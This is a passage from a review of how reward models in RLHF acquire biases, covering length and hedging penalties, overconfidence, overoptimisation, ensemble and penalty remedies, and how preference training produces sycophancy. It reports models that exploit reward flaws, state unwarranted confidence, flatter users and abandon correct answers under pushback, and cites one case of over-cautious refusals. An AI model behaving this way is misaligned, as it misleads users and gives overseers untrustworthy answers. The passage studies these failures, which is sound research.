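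DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and when the lengths differed it strongly favored longer ones. The four newer models favored shorter ones. Fein and colleagues think the developers of these models overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Readers may well prefer a concise solution to a padded one, but a wrong solution should not score higher than a correct one because the correct one is wordy. The penalty may be specific to padding or to mathematics, since scores from all four newer models still tended to rise with length on the more varied answers in RewardBench 2.

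Researchers tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to multiple-choice questions. Ideally, a plain correct answer would score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong one. Hedging a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also scored a plain correct answer above its hedged version in every mathematics case, including those where it had misjudged which answer was correct, so the penalty did not depend on whether the model could answer the question.

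The position of the correct option also mattered. When a question listed its options in a sentence, the newer models tended to do better if the correct option came first, while DeBERTa did better if it came last. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap was 24 points on mathematics but only about 2 on a general knowledge exam.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. For 4,800 chatbot answers, they measured how much more predictable each answer was to each of ten language models than to the other nine. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The average strength of the correlation across all ten language models was only about 0.1. Quality might explain part of this, because text typical of a better language model may be better. The three Skywork reward models gave lower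 scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 models, which fits this explanation.

### Why one correction fixed some biases but not others

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. Fein and colleagues averaged h over answers with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average over matching answers without it. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction, p, that represents the feature. The correction removes this part of h before the model calculates the score:

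corrected h = h − (p · h)p

If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected h would be (0, 4). The score could then no longer depend on the first number.

Correcting the reward models almost eliminated the average hedging penalty and reduced the length bias in every model, although DeBERTa then did no better than chance. It reduced position bias in only some cases. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

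The correction did not fix sycophancy. Even on questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the reward models favored agreement with a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time. But agreement is often right, and the reward models seem to represent agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one in much the same way. Linear classifiers trained to tell the two apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the direction for agreement therefore reduced useful agreement. On mathematics questions, the AllenAI model's agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28% where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

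Fein and colleagues put style in the same category, arguing that it is hard to separate from content and varies between prompts, but their evidence for this is weaker. Linear classifiers detected style moderately well, with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.62. The same step had a similar result for length, which they count as an easy case.

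### Reward models on other people's comparisons

If a reward model has learned patterns specific to one dataset, its accuracy should fall on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training reward models on one dataset and testing them on the others in the same category. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset correctly predicted 79.3% of new choices from that dataset but only 61.0% of those in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

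Part of this drop occurred because Anthropic's comparisons are harder to predict. The same model trained directly on them reached only 72.6%, so about 12 of the 18 lost points came from training on different data. This was one of the worst cases, and the average loss across all pairings was 5.2 points. The study mainly examined large models that learn from a smaller model's labels, and with the simplest version of that method they lost about one point more.

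The datasets differ in the length of their preferred answers, which averaged 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56–59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but in only 34–43% in the harmlessness ones. A reward model could learn to favor longer answers from the helpfulness datasets and shorter ones from the harmlessness datasets. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts and in who judged the answers. For example, UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect real disagreement about what makes a good answer, and the experiment cannot separate this from superficial habits.

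### From a penalty on hedging to an overconfident policy

A bias in the reward model matters most if the policy learns it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced a bias towards high stated confidence from the reward model into the policy. They attached random confidence scores to answers in RewardBench and compared the rewards for the same answer with a high score (7–10) and a low one (0–3). The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, even for the worse answers.

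The team then trained policies and measured their calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% but only 70% of its answers are right, its error is 20 percentage points.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When the Llama policy answered directly, without reasoning first, its calibration error fell on four of six test sets after ordinary RLHF. In a cleaner test, they used training prompts that asked for a confidence score and varied only the reward model, comparing the original with a version trained further to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The policy trained with the corrected version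 had a lower calibration error on all six test sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error was 40 points instead of 55. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence, at least when training rewards explicit statements of confidence.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to multiple-choice options before and after post-training. The average calibration error rose from 6 points to 22, while accuracy improved by about 5 points. The increase in calibration error ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for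 the smallest Gemma model.

These figures cover all of post-training, so they do not show how much RLHF contributed. About 3 points of the rise came from the chat format alone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own response than when a user supplied it. The gap was 16–27 points, depending on how the team asked. The team improved calibration without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

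Leading models have not clearly overcome the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 of them to state their confidence in their answers to 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two of the 15 beat the only human tester, but one person is a weak benchmark.

### A verbal habit traced to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar process in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses.

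OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with these words. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI says the pattern spread from answers given under the Nerdy prompt to other answers, and that the company then reinforced it by reusing model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning.

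The account does not say whether human comparisons shaped this reward, so raters may not have contributed to the goblin references. Still, the reward was clearly meant for a general style and favoured an incidental feature, which then appeared where nobody had asked for it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and showed the same pattern, so the company added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to suppress it.

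## Attempts to repair the reward signal

OpenAI dealt with its goblins by removing the reward that favoured them. Developers usually cannot delete a faulty reward model, because they would also lose everything it learned from the raters. The KL penalty does not correct the faults, since it mostly has the same effect as stopping training earlier. The remedies below try to improve the scores by combining several reward models, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, or subtracting points for a feature that the reward model overvalues.

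### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree about ordinary answers and disagree about unusual ones. An ensemble uses this by scoring each answer with several models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. The first takes the mean. The other two are pessimistic: one takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

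combined score = mean − w · variance

Suppose five reward models each give a sound answer 1.5 points. Four give a flawed answer 1 point, but the fifth overrates it at 6. The flawed answer then has a higher mean than the sound one (2 against 1.5) but a lower minimum (1 against 1.5). Its scores have a variance of 4, so subtracting w times the variance from the mean, with w = 0.5, gives it a combined score of 0, compared with 1.5 for the sound answer.

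Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao's experiments, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of raters. Their main ensemble had five proxies of 44 million parameters, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, final gold scores were about 30% higher with ensembles than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither pessimistic method led to overoptimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation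 required a penalty twenty times as large, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

Results with human comparisons are less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when scoring the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

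Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. When the largest reward models were used to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors.

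Even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent some unwanted changes in the policy's output. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. About 8% of answers in the human comparisons did, and lists were equally common among winning and losing answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a pessimistic rule had no disagreement to penalise.

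Simple arithmetic explains the limit. If each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance u², the average of k models has an error variance of

s² + u²/k

If s² and u² are both 1, five models reduce the variance from 2 to 1.2, and a hundred reduce it only to 1.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained policy. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, a policy optimised against a growing ensemble approaches the one that the true reward would produce, but if the models share errors, the policy continues to exploit them.

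Ensembles also take a lot of compute to run. One version that needs less compute gives a single network several scoring layers, or heads. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024), a reward model with three heads did about as well as three separate models. But its heads share almost the whole network, so they probably share more errors than separate models do.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights into a single model. This works only because the models start from the same pretrained network and stay close enough that their average is also a good model. Each run memorises mislabelled comparisons differently, and averaging weakens what the runs do not share. In summarisation tests, a policy trained against an averaged model beat one trained against a single model 79.4% of the time,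 according to the study's automated judge. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the peak of a separate control reward and delayed its later collapse, but did not prevent it. The shared pretraining that the method requires also made some of Eisenstein's ensembles less varied.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Raters can supply information that the existing comparisons lack by judging the answers the policy now gives, but no way of combining reward models can add it.

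In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained policies against one reward model and checked them with another. They warned that the two models might fail in the same way, so the check was not conclusive. They also collected new comparisons and retrained, because the existing data had too few high-scoring answers.

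The most detailed study of repeated rounds of RLHF, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), is a simulation that used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. It ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, the gold model compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it.

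The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. After the first round, policies more than about 200 nats from the original policy had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at that distance, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. These diminishing returns fit Gao's formula, by which the second round should add more than twice as much as the fourth.

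Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the amount of data had quadrupled by the end. But reward models trained only on the latest round also did much better than the first one without using more comparisons, so fresh answers help in themselves.

The choice of starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the original supervised model in each round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, which left few different answers for a better reward model to reinforce. Starting from a point partway back towards the earlier policy helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

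These are small models, and the simulation leaves out human mistakes. A person who misses an error in the first round may miss it again in the fourth, and the new comparisons then reinforce the error.

### Penalising one known bias

When developers know that a reward model overvalues length, they can subtract points for length. This is cheap and does make answers shorter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, investigated what else it does. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open chat model, to maximise

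reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, every 25 extra tokens cost 2 points. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of those that penalised hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. The training algorithm, GRPO, drew four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The team trained four policies with different random seeds at each penalty strength, for 600 steps each, and then tested them on new questions.

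| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, MMLU (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Open-question accuracy, TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

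The stronger penalty shortened answers by a sixth without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But the policy answered fewer open questions correctly, stated more confidence, and became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction blocks one way of raising the score and optimisation shifts the policy towards another. They argue that this reward model already penalises hedges, and that a length penalty increases the incentive to drop them because they take up tokens. They cite a similar case from Miao and colleagues (2025), in which policies trained with a length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals.

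The experiment supports this explanation only in part. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, but only 4 of those 19 extra points came from higher confidence, and the other 15 came from lower accuracy. The team did not test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change, or whether the policies refused more questions. They also measured sycophancy, which showed no clear trend.

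Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was also little length bias to correct. The penalty of 4 brought answers back to roughly their original length, and the harm at that strength was borderline statistically significant. The harm was clear at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than before training. The experiment used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it doesn't establish how common the effect is. The size of the loss is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for open-question accuracy at λ = 8.

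### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers often check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such check can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

The reason is that the result of training also depends on the starting policy, in particular on which features go together in its answers. Suppose that a reward model gives g points for each unit of length, and a correction removes them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, the correction changes the trained policy's average for any feature by

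−(g/β) · covariance of that feature with length

For example, when g = β, the correction shortens the answers by one standard deviation for each of four starting policies. Confidence and quality are also measured in standard deviations.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Bias removed |
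| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and fixed test set, so the scores on that set are the same in every row. Adding questions to the set or measuring more features in it does not help, because the covariances that matter are those in the starting policy's answers. The theorem proves that such cases exist by constructing starting policies that produce them. It does not establish how often real corrections end in substitution.

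Tests that only count correct rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks all answers as before, but the effect on the policy is the same as doubling β.

The team's second theorem is that testing optimised policies resolves the ambiguity. A developer trains one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then measures quality and the other features in each policy's answers. In the example, this directly reveals the changes in confidence and quality. The proof is short because these changes define the four outcomes. The test is difficult to apply in practice because it requires a measure of true quality and a complete list of unwanted features. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, would still miss a shift towards jargon. They also advise repeating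 the test with at least two different starting policies.

### Published corrections under this test

Lamparth and colleagues applied part of this test to two existing length corrections, using five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. The first correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best of 64 only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The correlation also changed sign for three of the reward models, which now gave higher rewards to shorter answers. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the answers chosen by the AllenAI reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy with the other four models changed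 by less than a percentage point.

The linear correction by Fein and colleagues did better. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models. For four of them, answers chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it in 51.5–54.4% of comparisons. For the fifth, the AllenAI model, they won only 46.2%. Neither test measured whether other biases had grown.

The team also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training, and found none with enough evidence to confirm that it had removed a bias without creating another. Quality fell in at least one setting for five methods, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test just described. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.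 Some of these methods may have worked as intended, but none of the studies measured how confident the optimised policy had become, which is the feature that shifted in the team's own experiment.

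## How rater preferences turn into sycophancy

Few raters would defend giving extra points for padding or jargon, but raters may genuinely prefer an answer that takes their side. If they do, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will push a policy towards sycophancy, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

### The founding evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the assistants Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or mathematics solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often dropped correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a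 user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To test whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A regression predicted the rater's choice from these labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features as the score. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of winning, other things being equal. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

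Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model behind Claude 2 picked the best of up to 32 answers, its picks repeated fewer of the user's mistakes as the number of answers rose. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and misattributed poems both became more common. The team also tested the same reward model with a request for truthful answers placed before each conversation. It then consistently picked less sycophantic answers, so it could have penalised more sycophancy than it did without the request.

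In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, so many probably believed the false answers rather than feeling flattered by them. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

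### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which training makes a policy more sycophantic. Consider a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the mistake. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the change in the agreement rate is

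covariance of A with e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β)

where r is the reward and the starting policy's answers determine both quantities. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) The agreement rate rises exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers tend to carry more of the exponential weight that training gives to high scores.

Because every answer either agrees or corrects, the result simplifies. Let p be the agreement rate before training, m₁ the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among correcting ones. Then

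new agreement rate = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Suppose a model agrees with the mistaken user 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. At β = 1, m₁ is e, or about 2.72, and m₀ is 1. The agreement rate rises to (0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1), or 64%. The table gives the results for other starting rates and stronger optimisation.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.2 |
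|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |

A model that is sure of the answer barely shifts at β = 1, because it gives almost no answers that agree with the user for training to reinforce. The change in the agreement rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the rate before training. This product is 0.24 when p is 40% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the problem, but the table suggests that this does not hold when β is low. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀ from any starting point. At β = 0.2 that factor is about 148, which would raise an agreement rate of 1% to about 60%.

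When optimisation is weak, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on the reward tilt. This is the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones. The change is roughly p(1 − p) times the tilt, divided by β. In the example, this gives a rise of 2.4 points at β = 10.

Under stronger optimisation, rare high scores can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers still score 1, while 5% of correcting answers are excellent and score 5, and the rest score 0. The tilt is 0.75 in favour of agreement, and at β = 10 the agreement rate rises slightly, from 40% to 42%. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, the few excellent corrections outweigh this tilt and the agreement rate falls to 18%. Similarly, a few very persuasive flattering answers can outweigh a reward model's general preference for correction.

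### From raters' choices to reward tilt

If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters' choices exactly and there is unlimited data, the reward tilt equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Even a mild bias can have a large effect if optimisation is strong. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of such pairs, the tilt is only 0.2, but at β = 0.1 it raises the agreement rate from 40% to 83%.

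A majority of raters preferring agreement does not always make the tilt positive, though, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so obsequious that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the tilt is slightly negative. When the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices badly, the tilt and the average log-odds can even have opposite signs, unless the raters' bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

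### A penalty that cancels the rise

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with mistaken users. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, which multiplies m₁ by e^(−λ/β). The agreement rate stays at p when the reduced m₁ equals m₀, so the required penalty is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already no larger than m₀. In the example, λ = 1 · log(e/1) = 1. Agreeing and correcting answers then both score 0, and agreement stays at 40%. Among all policies that don't exceed the starting agreement rate, the resulting one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the reward model taught, but it leaves the original 40% in place.

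The penalty should apply only when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong, and using it requires a program that can detect agreement. Any such program makes mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. That result is encouraging, but penalising length produced overconfidence in one experiment, so a proper test would need to measure more than agreement.

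### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure reward tilt, the team used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it, and several public reward models scored them. The tilt was positive, meaning that endorsements scored higher on average than corrections, on roughly 30–40% of prompts. It was positive slightly more often when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

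The team then tested whether tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-n sampling to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with positive tilt and fell on those with negative tilt. The team had measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so this result doesn't simply restate the formula. The tilt seems to depend mainly on the prompt and the reward model, so developers could measure it before training.

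The model was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning. The share of prompts with positive tilt cannot explain this increase by itself, because the size of each tilt and the starting agreement rate also matter. The comparison did not separate the effects of these factors.

### Sycophancy before RLHF

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that pretrained models were sycophantic, which suggests that raters are not the only cause. In their tests, a user gives a short biography and a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which of two options the model supports. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither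 increased nor removed this tendency. As a possible explanation, Perez and colleagues suggested that pretraining text contains many discussions among people with similar views.

In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) then ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models and got a different result. Two of the base models agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. Larger base models were no more sycophantic, but two later instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic. Readers of the post suggested that the two experiments differed in how they calculated agreement or ended the prompts, but changing these details made little difference. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already learned to imitate an assistant, and Perez replied that they had not. Differences in pretraining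 data remain a possible explanation.

Newer open models look more like Anthropic's. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that three base models agreed with the user in 71–72% of their clear answers to the same kinds of question.

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, and the other is abandoning an answer when the user objects. They tested 13 model versions from five open lineages, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They recorded how far each suggestion shifted the model's probabilities and whether its answer changed.

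How often a model changes its answer can differ from how strongly a suggestion influences it. If a model gives the right option a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, the right option leads by about 2.1 nats. If the probabilities are 98% and 1%, the lead is 4.6 nats. A suggestion that shifts both models 3 nats toward the wrong option changes only the first model's answer. Post-training made these leads two to twenty times larger, so a released model could change its answer less often than its base model without being any less open to influence.

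Every base model already deferred to claims in the question. Base models and the released models trained from them ranked sources similarly, for example giving a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger. Of 200 such comparisons, 196 went in the same direction before and after post-training. Some of this deference is priming, since just mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

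The tendency to abandon an answer when challenged mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user objected without giving a reason, base models largely kept their correct answers, and every post-trained version abandoned them more often than its base did. Models gave up their answers even more often when the user named a wrong alternative. Post-trained models adopted that alternative 61–100% of the time when the user suggested it in reply to their answer, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came with the question.

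### Which stage of post-training is responsible

Yang and colleagues followed three open models through their training stages. The first test in the table measures how often the models changed a right answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal. The second uses the opinion questions, and the third covers advice that flatters the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Released (%) |
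|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 66 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 48 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

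Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which uses no preference comparisons.

These results count against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models, but they do not rule out an influence from human raters. Much of the supervised data came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training, so raters' preferences could have entered through those models. The preference stage also relied heavily on AI. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, language models wrote most of the paired answers, and an AI judge or a fixed rule chose the preferred answer in each pair.

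OLMo 3 shows how much a rule for labelling preference data can affect sycophancy. For half of its preference data, the developers always marked the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give up a correct answer when challenged. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 gave up correct answers to 1,000 factual questions, averaged over 11 short challenges. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO. Training only on the Qwen pairs gave 35%, and swapping the winners and losers in those pairs gave 0.6%.

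This is strong causal evidence that preference training can create sycophancy, because the prompts and answers were the same and only the labels changed. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise for the same model, from 61% to 64%, probably because their test was harsher. Their rebuttals escalated to invented justifications and citations, which overturned most of the model's correct answers even before the preference stage. For Tülu 3, both teams found a slight fall at this stage, and Yao and colleagues also found a fall. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled. Whether sycophancy rises or falls therefore depends on the preference data, not just on the method.

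However, the pairs did not obviously reward agreement. Winning answers agreed with the user slightly less often than losing ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it won 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy did not reduce it.

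DPO probably taught the student to resemble the large model and differ from the small one, including in ways that the training answers did not reveal. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This is consistent with the covariance formula, which applies to any reward, including the one that DPO implies. But it suggests that a model can become more sycophantic even when the comparisons do not favor agreement.

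### Is sycophancy a failure outside the rater distribution?

If raters prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user, the feedback itself is flawed. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward model fit that preference more closely. This kind of sycophancy would appear even on the prompts and answers the raters judged, so it isn't caused by going beyond them.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for this preference in three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). An AI grader rated how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The figures below are the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

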